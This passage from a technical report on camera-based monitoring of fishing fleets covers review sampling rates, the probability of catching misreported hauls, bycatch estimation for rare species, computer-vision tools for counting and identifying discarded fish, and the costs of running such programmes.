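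Australia's limits were less formal, but its sampling rules are stricter in one respect. AFMA's 2022 paper *Australia's Perspectives on the Benefits of Electronic Monitoring* gives a minimum of one haul a month as well as the 10 per cent for each boat, so a skipper who fishes little still has some footage reviewed.

New England's groundfish boats have had much higher review rates. Most of them fish in sectors, groups that share a quota, and must accept monitoring on their trips. NOAA Fisheries' *Fisheries of the Northeastern United States; Northeast Multispecies Fishery; Amendment 23* allowed these boats to use cameras in place of human monitors, under either an audit or a maximised-retention design. For audit vessels, NOAA Fisheries (2024) set the review rate for that fishing year at 35 per cent for boats already in the programme and 50 per cent for new ones. The agency checks new boats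 more closely until it has some record of how well their logbooks match the video.

Pierre and colleagues cite a simulation of the same fishery that arrived at the same lower figure. The simulated review was meant to correct the logbooks as well as test them. If crews logged 300 kilograms of discards on the reviewed hauls and reviewers found 360, multiplying the logbook total for all hauls by 1.2 would give a better estimate for the fleet. This works if crews who discard more also log more, even when they log too little, and in New England the logbook and video figures did rise and fall together. In the example year, 35 per cent was the lowest review rate that kept the coefficient of variation, the typical error of an estimate as a share of the estimate, at 30 per cent for all 12 species.

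For fishing year 2026, the agency announced a preliminary target of monitoring all the sectors' trips, with either human monitors or audit-model cameras, according to PolicyRisk's *2026 Fish Quotas Locked In* (2026). Trips with cameras would count toward full coverage just as trips with human monitors would, although most of the camera footage could go unwatched.

Audits work only if logbooks are reasonably accurate, because when a whole fleet under-reports, nearly every audit would fail. For longliners in Micronesia and the Marshall Islands, whose logbooks omitted much of the catch, Pierre and colleagues recommend using the camera data directly until reporting improves.

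Alaska's hook and pot boats have no logbook audit either. The estimates of what the fleet kept and discarded come directly from the reviewed sample. Reviewers watched half the hauls in 2017, and managers later cut this to a third for most gear to save time and money. They choose trips at random, and if a chosen trip had only one or two hauls, reviewers watch them all.

### Maximised retention

The maximised-retention design moves most of the counting from the video to the dock. Crews must land nearly everything, dock staff weigh and identify it, and video reviewers only check that nothing went over the side. Size limits normally force crews to throw small fish back, so New England boats under this design could land undersized fish of the species for which they held quota, according to the Gulf of Maine Research Institute's *Electronic Monitoring (EM)*. Dealers reported the landings and a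 dockside monitor verified them. The institute piloted the design from August 2018 to January 2023, when Amendment 23 made it a regular option for large boats that catch too much to sort in front of a camera. The government suspended it in fishing years 2024 and 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Nine Firms Greenlit for Northeast Fish Catch Tracking*.

Alaska's pollock trawlers use the same design on a larger scale, but Thom and Braby's comparison shows that their reviewers do a different task. On the hook and pot boats, reviewers identify and count all the catch, kept and discarded, and managers use the counts during the season. On the pollock trawlers, reviewers record only discards, and the regional office uses the results to check compliance with the retention rule and the limits on salmon.

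Camera blind spots matter more under maximised retention than in an audit. In an audit, an animal discarded out of view makes one haul's count too low. Under maximised retention, it does not appear in the record at all, because the landing figures are the catch record and the crew no longer have to routinely log each discard.

### Fifty per cent in the Atlantic

In the newest American programme, Atlantic longliners have carried cameras since June 2015, mainly so that the agency can check their reports of bluefin tuna, which they are not allowed to target. Reviewers aim to watch 10 per cent of hauls and at least one from each active vessel every year. They draw the sample mostly from the times and places where boats have caught bluefin before. Pierre and colleagues report that the programme works as an incentive but that reviewing so little footage makes it hard to detect a trend in under-reporting.

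In 2026 NOAA Fisheries opened parts of two areas off the south-eastern United States that had been closed to longlines for more than 20 years, because it had almost no recent data on what longlines would catch there. The rule took effect on 3 April, according to the Federal Register's *Atlantic Highly Migratory Species; Spatial Fisheries Management; Amendment 15* (2026). NOAA Fisheries' *Amendment 15 to the 2006 Consolidated HMS Fishery Management Plan* caps fishing at 380 hauls between February and April in one area, the Charleston Bump, and 250 hauls a year in the other, off eastern Florida. Owners who choose to fish there must pay for reviewers to watch footage of half the hauls on each trip.

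NOAA Fisheries first proposed to review every haul. Fishers objected that the expense would keep them out, which would have defeated the purpose of opening the areas. NOAA Fisheries (2024) reduced the rate to 50 per cent, arguing that this was still high enough to encourage accurate reporting of bycatch, and NOAA Fisheries (2026) confirmed it in the final decision. However, reviewing fewer hauls makes estimates of the catch of rare animals less precise.

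Each owner hires a certified company to do the review. NOAA Fisheries' *Electronic Monitoring Vendor Certification for Pelagic Longline Monitoring Areas* (2026) requires a sworn statement that the company and its employees have no stake in a federally managed fishery and accept no gifts from people in the industry. The rule exempts the review fee, so a company could still lose a customer by reporting too many errors. According to PolicyRisk's *NOAA Unleashes Spy Tech for East Coast Longline Fishermen*, companies must keep the video for at least two years, which would give the agency time to check their work against the original footage.

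### What a 10 per cent audit can catch

The chance that an audit finds a false entry depends on how many there are. Take a boat that makes 100 hauls in a season, of which the skipper misreports five, and a reviewer who watches 10 hauls chosen at random. It is easiest to calculate the chance that all five false entries escape. The first escapes if it is among the 90 unwatched hauls, with a probability of 90/100. If it does, 89 unwatched places remain among the other 99 hauls, so the second escapes with a probability of 89/99, and so on:

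90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96 = 0.58

The audit therefore has a 42 per cent chance of including at least one of the five. In general, with N hauls, K of them misreported and n reviewed, the chance is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of different ways to choose n hauls from N. The table gives the result for 100 hauls at three review rates that American and Australian managers have used.

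| Hauls reviewed out of 100 | 1 misreported | 5 misreported | 20 misreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 90% |
| 35 | 35% | 89% | over 99% |
| 50 | 50% | 97% | over 99% |

A 10 per cent audit will probably miss a skipper who misreports once, but it is good at finding those who do so habitually, especially over several seasons. If a skipper misreports five hauls a season for three seasons, there is only a 20 per cent chance that none of those hauls is audited.

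These figures assume that a reviewer who watches a misreported haul will notice the false entry. That is reasonable for a kept tuna but, as the earlier comparisons show, optimistic for a shark cut loose in the water. If reviewers notice only half of the false entries they watch, the chance of catching the skipper with five false entries falls from 42 to 23 per cent. Reviewing more footage cannot reveal a discard that no camera recorded.

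How much an audit finds also depends on what happens when a boat fails. If reviewers only correct the hauls in the sample, they will find an average of 0.5 of the five false entries. If one failure leads them to watch the whole season, the average rises to about two, because the sample has a 42 per cent chance of catching at least one false entry, and the full review then finds all five. Escalation therefore makes a small sample far more effective, and it adds little cost as long as most boats pass.

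If 10 per cent of footage is reviewed, a skipper who weighs the gain from a false entry against the likely penalty will find it worthwhile unless the penalty is more than ten times the gain. At a review rate of 50 per cent, a penalty of more than twice the gain is enough to deter that skipper. Few skippers will do this calculation, and some report honestly whatever the odds. But it explains why managers can replace some review with heavier consequences, and why a 10 per cent review rate that works in one fleet may not work in another with weaker enforcement.

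### Why rare animals need more review

Estimating a fleet's catch is a different task from finding a dishonest skipper, and it is very difficult for rare animals. If 500 of 1,000 hauls catch yellowfin tuna and 10 catch a turtle, reviewers who watch 100 hauls at random will see yellowfin in about 50. Multiplying that count by ten gives an estimate that is typically within about 10 per cent of the true number of hauls with yellowfin.

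Suppose vessels catch 10 turtles and reviewers watch footage of a tenth of the hauls. They should see one turtle on average, which would give the correct estimate of 10. But there is about one chance in three that they will see none and estimate zero, and if they see two, they will estimate 20. The typical error is 94 per cent of the true figure. To reduce it to 30 per cent, reviewers would have to watch just over half the hauls.

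Pierre and colleagues made this calculation for tuna fisheries in the western and central Pacific with a simulation tool called EMoptim. They assumed that cameras recorded all fishing and that no logbook supplemented the footage. The table shows the share of longline hauls that reviewers would have to watch to get a coefficient of variation of 30 per cent. The right-hand column is for stratified sampling, in which managers divide the fishery into areas (here blocks of 25 by 30 degrees) and set a separate review rate for each.

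| Animals | Hauls that catch none | Random review of the whole fishery | Stratified by area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellowfin tuna | 0% | 8% | about 1% |
| Porbeagle shark | 40–80% | 9–12% | 3–4% |
| Marine turtles | 90–95% | 76–99% | 9–95% |
| Seabirds (all species) | 95% | 99% | 18% |
| Black-footed albatross | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| Marine mammals | 99% | 92% | 87% |

The required review rate also rises steeply with the precision managers want. For yellowfin, reducing the error from 30 to 10 per cent raises the random review rate from 8 to 26 per cent. For porbeagle sharks, if four hauls in five catch none, the same reduction raises the rate from about 12 to 90 per cent.

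These percentages are planning guides, not measurements. The public data were grouped into blocks of five degrees of latitude and longitude, which hide differences between individual hauls, and Pierre and colleagues took the share of hauls that catch none of a species from other studies. When they ran the simulation 10,000 times instead of 1,000, the stratified figure for marine mammals rose from 87 to about 99 per cent. The range for turtles is wide because it depends on whether 90 or 95 per cent of hauls are assumed to catch none. But the difference between common and rare species is much larger than these uncertainties.

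The tool could also search for one review rate to serve several purposes. In the purse seine fishery, about 1 per cent was enough for yellowfin alone, but adding the oceanic whitetip shark, which is absent from 99 per cent of hauls, raised the rate to about 99 per cent. Managers who want full data on every species must therefore review at the rate the rarest one requires. Pierre and colleagues suggest a cheaper combination in which reviewers watch every haul for protected species but list the fish on only 20 per cent of them. Similarly, in Australia's gillnet, hook and trap fishery, reviewers check all footage for protected animals in areas important to sea lions and list the catch on a sample.

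### Random or risk-based selection

Managers could also make better use of the same reviewer hours by assigning them to the hauls most likely to contain a problem. Suppose again that five of 100 hauls are misreported, and that managers consider 20 of the hauls risky because of where the boat fished. If all five false entries are among those 20, reviewing 10 of them gives a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one, compared with 42 per cent for 10 chosen at random from all 100. If all five are among the other 80, reviewers will find none.

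Dividing the reviews between the hauls thought to be risky and the rest guards against a wrong guess about the risk. With five reviews in each group, the chance is 81 per cent if the managers have guessed correctly and 28 per cent if they have not. Pierre and colleagues recommend roughly this approach, with higher review rates in areas where existing data show a need and a random review of at least 5 per cent everywhere else, to catch changes such as a fleet moving to new grounds or a bycatch problem nobody knew about.

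Several programmes already combine random and risk-based selection. Chile's analysts prioritise fishing where discarding or bycatch is more likely, then choose hauls from it at random. Under a plan for 90 longliners in Fiji, reviewers would have watched all footage of high-risk fishing and 5 per cent of the rest, or about 22 per cent overall. In Alaska, reviewers watch a random sample of trips unless the observer programme or the enforcement office asks for others, for instance because a boat's position track looks odd.

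When reviewers target the worst fishing, they see more discards per haul than the fleet average, so scaling their count up to the whole fleet gives a figure that is too high. Scientists can correct for this if they know each haul's chance of selection, but they will not know it if an enforcement officer chose the hauls informally. Targeting may also deter misreporting less than random selection does, because skippers can learn which hauls attract reviewers and misreport the others.

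### Does a 10 per cent audit change what skippers write?

Reviewing 10 per cent of the footage cannot give a good count of most rare animals. The argument for it is that skippers will report these animals themselves because somebody might check. Emery, Noriega and colleagues tested this claim in *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers* by comparing the Australian fleet's logbooks from the six financial years before cameras became compulsory, 2009–10 to 2014–15, with those from the two years after.

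The researchers tested whether skippers logged more per unit of fishing once cameras were aboard, although the logbook rules had not changed. They did not use the video. To keep boats that joined or left the fishery from distorting the comparison, they included only those that had fished in all eight years, which were 28 of 66 tuna longliners and 16 of 59 gillnetters. They limited the gillnetters to Bass Strait, between Tasmania and the mainland, because sea lion closures further west had changed where boats fished there. Their statistical model allowed the spread of the figures to differ between years with and without cameras, and they counted a change as significant only if chance would produce it less than 1% of the time.

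The tuna longliners' logbooks changed as follows.

| Logged per 1,000 hooks | Six years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Target fish kept | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| Target fish discarded | 0.70 | 1.37 |
| Other saleable fish discarded | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Bycatch discarded | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Marine turtles | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Seabirds | 0.0006 | 0.0054 |

Skippers logged about one turtle per 500,000 hooks before the cameras were installed and about one per 83,000 afterwards. Logged seabirds rose ninefold, and logged discards roughly doubled in every group. The small rise in target fish kept could easily be due to chance.

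The figure for kept fish did not change. Dock staff had verified it both before and after 2015, so the cameras should not have affected it. If more fish in the ocean had caused the increases in discards, the boats would probably have brought home more fish as well.

Gillnet skippers changed their reporting less, and they seem to have responded to what AFMA said it would check. Their logged discards rose significantly only for gummy shark, their main target. Six months into the programme, AFMA had told them it would tolerate incomplete discard records, and their logbook at first asked only for weights. But AFMA had made clear that it wanted dolphins and sea lions reported. Logged dolphins rose from 0.0002 to 0.0022 per 1,000 metres of net, and seals and sea lions from 0.0001 to 0.0012.

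Emery and colleagues could not rule out that reports rose because animals had become more abundant or easier to catch, or because individual boats had changed their methods. But they thought it unlikely that so many species would increase at once, especially turtles and seabirds, which breed slowly. Landings had been steady and the boats had fished in broadly the same places. Older studies had also found under-reporting in both fisheries. When AFMA increased monitoring off South Australia, using both observers and cameras, gillnet crews reported 27 dolphins in 2010–11, compared with 13 in the previous four years combined.

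The researchers had no similar group of boats without cameras for comparison, because nearly all the full-time boats got cameras at once. The audits, the feedback reports and AFMA's meetings with the industry also began around the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the logbooks which of them mattered most. The nearest thing to a control is a pilot trial in Palau, where Gilman and colleagues found no significant difference between the logbooks of longliners with and without cameras. Nobody there audited the logbooks at random or sent the crews feedback. Emery and colleagues conclude that the audit and feedback probably caused at least part of the Australian change. The contrast with Palau supports this conclusion, but the Palau boats belonged to a different fleet with different reporting habits.

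The study does not show that 10 per cent is the right rate. It compares an audit with no audit, so a 5 per cent review might have worked as well, and a 30 per cent review might have worked better. Two years is also a short period. Reporting increased but was still incomplete, as the comparison of camera and logbook counts on the same fleet found large gaps in discards up to 2020. At the time of the study, AFMA had no general standard for how closely a logbook must match the video and no set penalty for falling short. Emery and colleagues recommended both, with penalties such as full review or an observer at the skipper's expense, and expected reporting to improve further if AFMA adopted them.

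According to AFMA's 2022 paper, reports of protected animals in the tuna fisheries rose after 2015 and then declined. The agency attributes the decline to better measures for keeping animals off the gear, and cites the continued match between logbooks and video as evidence that skippers had not stopped reporting. That is plausible, but with only a tenth of the hauls under review, reviewers will see too few turtles and seabirds to easily distinguish a modest drop in honest reporting from a real fall in catches.

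## Software that finds, counts and identifies fish

If software did part of the watching, managers could afford to check every haul, including the few with turtles or seabirds that a small sample usually misses. To produce a catch record, software has to find the moments when fish come aboard, pick out each fish, follow it from frame to frame so that it counts only once, identify the species, estimate the size, and determine whether the crew kept it. Errors build up over these steps. If software got each of three steps right for 90 per cent of the fish, and the errors were unrelated, it would get all three right for only 73 per cent.

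### Finding the catch in the video

Sensors on the winch and drum show when a vessel is hauling, but during a haul a longline camera may record an empty rail for minutes between fish. Qiao, Wang and Tuck (2021), in *Deep learning methods applied to electronic monitoring data*, trained software to extract the parts of the video that show a catch coming aboard, so that analysts could watch those and the rest would not need to be stored. The software found nearly 100 per cent of the catch events in video from three longline trips. The same work went to a working group of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission in March 2026 as *Automated catch detection* (2026).

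High recall (the share of real events that software finds) is very important at this step, because an analyst who sees only the clips cannot notice a fish that the software left out. If the operator then deletes the remaining video, nobody else can notice it either. But recall alone is not enough, since software that kept all the video would have a recall of 100 per cent and save no time. The time saved depends on how many clips show no fish.

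### Picking out each fish

On a trawler the catch travels along a conveyor belt, where the crew pick out the fish they want and let the rest fall down a chute into the sea. *CatchMonitor* (French, Mackiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses cameras above the belt to count what goes down the chute.

Overlapping fish are the main difficulty. *Deep Neural Networks for Analysis of Fisheries Surveillance Video* (French, Mackiewicz and colleagues, 2019) describes the team's first attempt, in which the software marked the parts of the picture that showed fish and then separated touching fish along any edges it detected. A small gap in an edge merged two fish into one, and a false edge cut one fish in two. The current version uses a network called Mask R-CNN, which first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then outlines the object in each.

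Conditions on working boats make it harder for software to find, count and identify fish. *Towards Visual Re-Identification of Fish using Fine-Grained Classification* (Thilakarathna, Avsar and colleagues, 2025) shows pictures in which the crew's hands cover the catch, fog clouds the lens, debris hides some of the fish, and video compression has reduced the image to coarse blocks. Spatter on the camera dome also obscures the view, and the light changes between day and night, with glare off wet fish in both.

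Better software cannot find fish that are completely hidden. In a Dutch trial on beam trawlers, people reviewing ordinary video counted over 20 per cent fewer discarded plaice than observers on board, mainly because fish lay on top of one another. *Towards Fully Documented Fisheries (FDF)* (van Mens, van Helmond and colleagues, 2026) describes CatchWAM, the system that Wageningen University & Research is building in response. It puts the camera in a lit box over the end of the belt, which keeps out dirt, hands and changes in daylight. The camera repeatedly records a line across the belt a few pixels wide, and a small computer joins the lines into one sharp image. The box takes up only about 25 centimetres of the belt, and the crew do not appear in the picture. CatchWAM improves the image considerably, but it still cannot show a plaice that lies under another fish.

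### Counting each fish once

A fish stays in view for many frames, so adding up the fish in every frame would count it many times. A tracker predicts where each fish will be in the next frame and links it to the outline that best overlaps that position. On a conveyor, most of a fish's movement comes from the belt, which CatchMonitor measures by matching marks on the belt's surface between frames. At the top speed French and colleagues allow for, 0.9 metres a second, a fish moves three centimetres between frames at 30 frames a second and nine at 10. They recommend 30 frames a second because smaller movements are easier to track.

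When a hand passes over a fish, the tracker may lose the fish and count it again when it reappears. CatchMonitor allows a fish to disappear for up to seven frames before it stops tracking it. It also avoids many double counts by counting fish only at the chute. The software often loses track of fish while the crew are gutting them, but the crew keep those fish, so they never reach the chute and the error doesn't affect the discard count.

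CatchWAM joins strips of video into one continuous picture of the belt. Each fish should appear in that picture once, which reduces the need for tracking. This works if the software uses the correct belt speed and nobody puts a fish back on the belt after it has passed the camera.

Thilakarathna and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise a fish that had left the camera's view and come back. They used 1,500 photographs of 454 fish, mostly of six similar North Sea species, laid out to imitate a conveyor belt. The network converts each picture into a list of 512 numbers, and training moves the lists for the same fish closer together and those for different fish further apart. To test it, they took one picture of each of 94 fish and ranked all the other pictures by similarity to it. The closest picture showed the same fish in 85 cases (90.43 per cent).

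That figure makes the method look better than it is. Each fish had 39 other pictures in the collection, and the software scored only 41.65 per cent for how well it ranked all 39, where 100 per cent is a perfect ranking. The researchers also supplied hand-drawn outlines, to test recognition separately from finding the fish, so they call the result an upper limit. Every fish in the test was already in the collection. On a real belt, the software must also decide whether a fish is new, which the researchers did not test.

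In the test, the first match was right 95 per cent of the time when the search pictures showed the same side of the fish with other fish touching it. The rate fell to 79 per cent when they showed the other side in full view, and to 72 per cent when they showed the other side with other fish touching it. Crews turn fish over whenever they handle them. In nearly all the mistakes, the software confused two fish of the same species, which would affect the number of fish counted but not the list of species.

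### Identifying the species

An early system for longliners shows how software can share this work with people. *Video-based Hierarchical Species Classification for Longline Fishing Monitoring* (Mei, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) used 3,021 video clips that US government scientists in Alaska had labelled. Each clip showed one fish, often bent or twisted, coming up over the rail. The fish belonged to 31 species in six groups, including flatfishes, rockfishes and sharks.

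The software scores each fish for each group and for each species within the group, then multiplies the two scores. If a fish scores 0.95 for rockfishes and 0.6 for one rockfish species, its final score for that species is 0.57. When the final score is below a threshold, the software reports only the group and leaves an expert to identify the species.

From single images, the software named the right species 82.3 per cent of the time, compared with 78.3 per cent for a standard classifier without groups. Averaging the scores over all the images in a clip raised this to 90.9 per cent, since a fish that is unrecognisable in one frame may be clear in another. When the software could give a group instead of a species, 96.4 per cent of its answers were right, but it gave only a group for 293 of the 617 test fish, so someone would still have to identify the species of nearly half the catch. Mei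 and colleagues also chose the threshold that worked best without using a separate set of clips for this step, so the software might do less well on new footage.

The method depends on the software giving low confidence scores to its wrong identifications. In 2019 French and colleagues found that scores for right and wrong identifications on trawler footage were too similar to show reliably whether a particular one was correct. They thought the scores could still help to choose which images people should label next.

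The software mostly confuses fish that look alike. When French and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on footage from commercial trawlers, it labelled 60 per cent of the whiting as haddock. On clearer footage from a research vessel, it labelled half of the saithe as haddock and half of the common dab as plaice. People find these species difficult too. Eight experts each identified 250 fish cut out of the video, 50 each of cod, haddock, whiting, saithe and hake. Seven agreed with the majority of their colleagues on 74 to 86 per cent of the fish, and the eighth on 51 per cent. The training labels come from experts like these, so some are wrong, and the software reproduces their mistakes.

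### Length, weight and whether the crew kept the fish

To measure a fish, software must convert pixels to centimetres. French and colleagues laid a printed chequerboard of known size on the belt and used it to correct for lens distortion and camera angle, so that the scale was constant across the whole belt. But a curled fish, or one with its tail under another, looks shorter than it is. Weight rises roughly with the cube of length, so if the software measures a fish 10 per cent short, its estimated weight will be about 27 per cent too low.

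A Dutch group, whose work French and colleagues review, trained its detector to estimate each fish's weight directly from the image, without measuring length. CatchMonitor produces a simpler output, a list of discarded fish with the species and time of each. CatchWAM identifies and counts fish, and van Mens and colleagues list measuring length and weight as later stages, although quotas are set by weight.

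Kept fish are easiest to tell from discarded ones on a belt with a single exit. CatchMonitor counts a fish as discarded once enough of its outline has passed over the edge into the chute. It counts only fish detected in at least six frames, which removes many false detections. It then identifies the species from up to 50 images, giving larger ones more weight, because the last frames before the chute are blurred and show only part of the fish. The method would not work on a longliner, where crews may cut a shark loose in the water or throw a fish back from anywhere on deck.

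### How accurately CatchMonitor counts discards

CatchMonitor's developers had video from six trawlers. Marine Scotland Science supplied the footage from vessels A to D, which it had collected in a pilot scheme that put cameras over the belts of Scottish boats. Cefas, the British government's fisheries science agency, supplied the footage from vessels E and F. The developers trained the system on about 110 hours of video, adjusted its settings on 18 hours and tested it on 20 hours of separate recordings from the same six boats.

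To teach the system species, staff at the two agencies labelled fish in still images, producing a set of 27,897 fish. It included 6,040 gurnards and 5,498 haddock but only 18 ling and two catfish, and more than a quarter were fish that staff could not identify. Because labelling was slow, the developers also trained the classifier on unlabelled fish. One copy of the network assigned a provisional species to a slightly altered picture of a fish, and the developers trained a second copy to give the same answer for a heavily distorted picture of that fish. This raised average accuracy, with each species weighted equally, from 44.4 to 53.8 per cent. Most of the gain was in species with few labelled examples.

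Several analysts counted the discards in each test video, and French and colleagues compared the software's count with the analysts' average. The last column gives the share of fish counted by the analysts that the software also recorded as the same species and at nearly the same place on the belt.

| Species | Labelled fish for training | Analysts' count | Software's count | Analysts' fish that the software matched |
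|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bib | 428 | 707 | 699 | 75% |
| Plaice | 534 | 835 | 763 | 59% |
| Gurnards | 6,040 | 3,724 | 3,170 | 57% |
| Dogfish | 376 | 300 | 316 | 51% |
| Whiting | 446 | 446 | 360 | 35% |
| Saithe | 1,477 | 942 | 1,642 | 88% |
| Haddock | 5,498 | 802 | 1,357 | 67% |
| Norway pout | 239 | 118 | 1,790 | 78% |
| Cod | 447 | 2 | 136 | 29% |
| Crab | 0 | 412 | 0 | 0% |
| Unidentifiable fish | 7,767 | 372 | 3,122 | 62% |
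| All discards | 27,897 | 13,033 | 18,537 | 58% |

The software counted 42 per cent more discards than the analysts did. Norway pout and unidentifiable fish account for about 4,400 of the 5,500 extra. Many of the pout were small fish that fell out of the guts of larger ones. Analysts leave these out because the crew did not catch them, but the software counted them.

Some totals are close despite large errors. The dogfish counts differ by only 16, but the software matched just half of the individual dogfish, so it must have missed about as many as it wrongly added. The matched shares are probably somewhat too low, because when many fish are in view, analysts sometimes log them all at once, before they reach the chute. The software's records of those fish are then too far away to count as matches.

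The software counted nearly 60 times as many cod as the analysts did. The test footage had almost no discarded cod, so even a small share of haddock or saithe misidentified as cod far outnumbered the real ones. A dozen categories in the test, of which crab was the largest, had no examples in the training set, and the software scored zero for each. French and colleagues kept those zeros in the averages to show how the system would perform in the field.

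Analysts disagreed with one another too. With agreement measured as the smaller of two counts divided by the larger, the analysts' totals agreed by an average of 77 per cent on the Scottish boats and 83 per cent on the Cefas boats. The software's total agreed with the analysts' average by 70 per cent. French and colleagues conclude that the overall estimates are not far from those of human analysts. That is fair for the total, but the software's agreement on individual species averaged 37 per cent, compared with 53 and 55 per cent for the analysts. The software's errors are also harder to correct. If analysts miscount in both directions, averaging several of their counts brings the total closer to the true number, but the same software would keep overcounting pout as it processed more footage.

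#### Vessels the software had not seen

All six boats in the 2026 test had also supplied training video, so the results do not show how CatchMonitor would perform on a new boat, where the camera angle, lighting and mix of fish would be different. In the 2019 study, French and colleagues tested species identification on vessels the classifier had not been trained on. They used data from four commercial trawlers and a research vessel, training the classifier on four of the five and testing it on the other, and repeated this with each vessel left out in turn.

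When the training set included other videos from the same boats, average accuracy on the commercial footage was 57 per cent. On boats outside the training set, it fell to 47 per cent. Results for single boats ranged from 38 to 66 per cent, although some of that spread comes from very small samples. The best boat's average included a perfect score for monkfish, based on two fish. Without monkfish, its average would have been just under 60 per cent.

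Staff on the research vessel had also run fish of known species past the camera, which gave the team about 20 times as many labelled fish as the commercial footage did, for far less work. But these tidy images were a poor substitute for footage from working boats. A classifier trained only on the research footage averaged 28 per cent on the commercial trawlers and labelled most of the fish as whiting.

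A fleet that adopts this kind of software will therefore probably need labelled images from many of its own vessels. The 2019 team found that after people had outlined the fish in 100 to 200 images from each belt, a model could outline most of the remaining fish well enough that staff only had to correct its mistakes. *Improved detection of discarded fish species through BoxAL active learning* (2024) describes a way to reduce labelling, in which a model selects the images that would help it most and people label only those. CatchMonitor's developers recommend collecting footage from more boats and more examples of scarce species, and ask crews to keep their hands off the last 50 to 75 centimetres of belt before the chute.

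### Ten turtles in 100,000 images

The cod result is an example of a general problem with rare animals. Suppose that cameras on a few boats produce 100,000 images, of which 10 show a turtle. Software with a recall of 90 per cent finds nine of them. If its false alarm rate, the share of images without a turtle that it wrongly reports, is only 0.1 per cent, it also reports turtles in about 100 of the other 99,990 images, so about one report in 12 is real.

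Overall accuracy hides this. The software is right about 99.9 per cent of the images, but a program that never reported a turtle would be right about 99.99 per cent of them. For a common animal, the same recall and false alarm rate give good results:

| Images showing the animal, out of 100,000 | Real finds | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 99 | 90% |
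| 50,000 | 45,000 | 50 | 99.9% |

An authority that used the software's reports as its turtle count would record 109 turtles instead of 10, and might close a fishery by mistake. The software is very useful if a person checks its reports, because checking 109 images takes a tiny fraction of the time needed for 100,000. The person would still miss the tenth turtle, because the software did not report that image.

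Managers can miss fewer turtles by lowering the score at which the software reports one. If the software then found every turtle but its false alarm rate rose to 1 per cent, a reviewer would have to dismiss about 1,000 false alarms, only a hundredth of the footage. Where a rule requires a count of every animal, the extra review is probably worthwhile.

The software's recall is hard to measure. If a test contains 10 turtles and the software finds nine, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to almost 100 per cent. Checking a random sample of 1,000 rejected images doesn't help much, because it would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including the missed turtle. A reliable test needs many turtles, on video that people have already watched in full. The test images must also come from separate events, since ten images could all show one turtle, and a single float could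 set off dozens of false alarms.

Software can narrow down the footage people watch, but someone still has to confirm what it finds and check a sample of what it rejects.

### What is in use and what is on trial

In Australia, the review platform that CVsionAI adapted for AFMA can support artificial intelligence and machine learning. AFMA plans to use these as the programme develops and expects them to speed up analysis and improve the detection of events, but it gives no figure for the time saved. In *Early lessons in deploying cameras and artificial intelligence technology*, Khokher, Little and Tuck (2022) describe the obstacles they met in developing software to identify and count target fish and bycatch on a working vessel.

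The Dutch system is further along than most trials but still experimental. CatchWAM prototypes have run for several months at a time on commercial boats, and the project has linked them to the electronic logbook so that they can enter discard data for each haul automatically. The project aims to identify plaice, whiting, mackerel, horse mackerel and herring with at least 80 per cent accuracy, and van Mens and colleagues expect to have reliable software for this on three types of vessel by the end of 2028.

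CatchWAM processes its images on board, partly because the earlier trial found that an ordinary 4G connection could not send one trip's video ashore during a weekend in port. Processing on board would remove the cost of sending, storing and reviewing video, but unless the system keeps some of its images, people ashore would lack the evidence they need to check the software. Van Mens and colleagues plan to have people check results where necessary and to keep retraining the software, but how independent those checks can be will depend on how many images the system keeps.

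OptiFish, a four-year EU project that began in 2024, is also at the testing stage. Allen reports in the EU's research magazine *Horizon* that teams from eight countries are trying out its tools at five pilot sites, from the North Sea to the Black Sea. They are testing cameras on beam trawlers, small boats, sorting tables and vessels that pump their catch aboard. One group is building a robotic arm to separate overlapping fish before they reach the camera. In Belgium, whose Flanders research institute leads the project, scientific observers cover only 1.5 per cent of fishing trips, which shows why there is demand for such tools.

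Allen also reports that an OptiFish partner's software correctly matched individual fish 90.43 per cent of the time as they moved along conveyor belts. The figure comes from Thilakarathna and colleagues, who used hand-drawn outlines and still photographs of a simulated belt, so it does not measure the accuracy of a catch count at sea.

Claims that software shortens review are much more common than measurements of the time saved. Qiao and colleagues say that automatic clips substantially reduce review time, but a figure would mean little without knowing how analysts worked before. Suppose a six-hour longline haul brings up 120 animals and the software extracts a 20-second clip of each, giving the analyst 40 minutes of video. Reviewers in Hawaii worked well at eight times normal speed, and at that speed the whole haul takes 45 minutes. If the analyst watched the clips at normal speed, the software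 would save only five minutes, and if it also extracted one empty clip for every real one, review would take longer than before. A convincing trial would time the same analysts on the same hauls with and without the software, at the speeds they normally use, and count the animals they missed each way.

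## What cameras cost and who pays

Reviewers' hours are among the largest costs of a camera programme, which is why owners and agencies hope that software will shorten them. But a boat with cameras also needs equipment, repairs, storage and somebody to run the scheme, and some of these cost about the same whether it fishes 20 days a year or 200. Observers charge by the day. To tell which is cheaper, an owner has to know how many days the boat fishes, and on how many of them it would otherwise have to carry an observer. (Dollar figures are in US dollars unless marked A$.)

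### Which costs grow with fishing

In *Maximized Retention Electronic Monitoring in the Northeast Multispecies Groundfish Fishery* (2022), Tokunaga, Mazzocco and Moore estimated yearly costs from a pilot on seven New England trawlers, which made more than 250 trips between May 2020 and December 2021. The boats fished under maximised retention, and reviewers watched video of every trip. The three economists had an interest in the results because they worked for the Gulf of Maine Research Institute, which ran the pilot and gave seed funding to its main camera company until June 2021.

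| Yearly cost for one boat | Small boat, 100 trips of 15 hours | Large boat, 27 trips of a week | Grows with fishing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment, spread over five years | $1,072 | $1,072 | No |
| Installation, repairs and remote help | $14,040 | $14,040 | Hardly |
| Video review, software and storage | $26,768 | $85,656 | Yes |
| Dockside monitoring | $22,000 | $14,018 | With each landing |
| Monitoring plan and postage of drives | $2,411 | $2,758 | Partly |
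| Total | $66,291 | $117,544 | |

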